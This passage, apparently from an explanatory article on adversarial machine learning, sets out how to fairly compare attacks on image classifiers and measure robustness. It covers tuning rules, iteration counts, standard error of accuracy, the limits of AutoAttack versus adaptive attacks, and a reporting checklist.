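The two kinds of comparison also need different rules for tuning. In a robustness test, a tester may try any number of step sizes on the test images and keep whatever works, because an adversarial example is valid however the tester found it. In a test of efficiency, those trials count towards the computation the attack uses. A fair alternative is to tune every attack on a separate set of images, with the same number of trials, and then keep the settings fixed during the test.

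Attack designers usually know their own attack best, so they may unintentionally tune it better than its rivals. Running every attack with its default settings, as AttackBench does, removes that advantage but favors attacks whose defaults happen to suit the test.

An attack should also run long enough to reach its full strength. Doubling the iterations is a simple check for a direct attack. For transfer attacks, Suya and colleagues recommend continuing until the success rate on the target levels off. An attacker can't determine when that has happened from the surrogate alone. In one of their tests, success on an adversarially trained target peaked after about ten iterations, while the loss on the surrogate kept improving until the end of the run.

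Small differences may be due to the choice of test images. If the measured accuracy is p on n randomly chosen images, its standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 50% accuracy, this gives:

| Images tested | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | ±9.8 |
| 500 | 2.2 points | ±4.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | ±3.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | ±1.0 |

A comparison of two attacks is much more precise when researchers test both on the same images, because only images broken by exactly one attack affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose one attack leaves 50% accuracy on 1,000 images and another leaves 48%. If the researchers tested them on separate sets of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, so the gap could easily be chance. If they used the same images, and the second attack alone broke 30 while the first alone broke 10, the standard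 error would be about 0.6 points, and the 2-point gap would be hard to explain by chance.

### Why a standard set of attacks isn't enough

By 2020, many designers knew they should test their defences with adaptive attacks, but often did so poorly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defences whose designers had tried to test them with such attacks. Some techniques worked on several defences, but no single strategy would have broken them all. The researchers concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because someone has to work out how each defence functions and fit the attack to it.

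AutoAttack, an automatic test, was released the same year, and later evidence supports using it as a minimum test. It needs no tuning, which prevents many of the mistakes that made earlier evaluations unreliable. In AttackBench, published in 2025, the two forms of Auto-PGD used in AutoAttack still ranked first and second under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, ahead of several newer attacks. This result supports those two components, but AttackBench didn't test search-based attacks or AutoAttack as a whole.

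A high score on AutoAttack is much weaker evidence than a low one. In 2024, the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence and Boytsov and colleagues' random ensemble both scored well on it and then failed against adaptive attacks. Both defences combined randomness with components that spoiled the gradients, and AutoAttack's fixed settings didn't allow for that combination. As of 2026, a low AutoAttack score is enough to reject a claim of robustness, provided the test stayed within the threat model. If a new kind of defence scores high, it should also be tested with an attack designed for it.

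### A reporting checklist

A paper that both introduces an attack and uses it to measure robustness should follow both columns.

| What to report | When comparing attacks | When measuring robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Use the same norm, budget and goal for every attack | State the norm, budget, goal and access |
| Knowledge | Give every attack the same outputs and surrogates, and include rivals that need less | Assume the attacker knows the whole defence |
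| Computation | Set one limit for all, and give passes, queries and running time | Keep going until accuracy stops falling, and say how far you went |
| Code and settings | Name the library, loss, step size and restarts, and tune every attack equally | Use whatever settings work best, and list them |
| Failures | Plot success against queries, or charge failures the full limit | Check failed runs for faults and masked gradients |
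| Scoring | Give each attack's own result and the images that only it broke | Give the worst case per image over all attacks |
| Range of budgets | Plot the whole curve and include hard targets | Plot accuracy until it falls to the level of guessing |
| Choice of attacks | Include the strongest known rival | Run gradient-based, search-based and transfer attacks, plus one designed for the defence |
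| Sampling error | Use the same images for every attack and count disagreements | Give the number of images and the standard error |
| Material to release | The attack's code | The network, the code and the saved adversarial examples |
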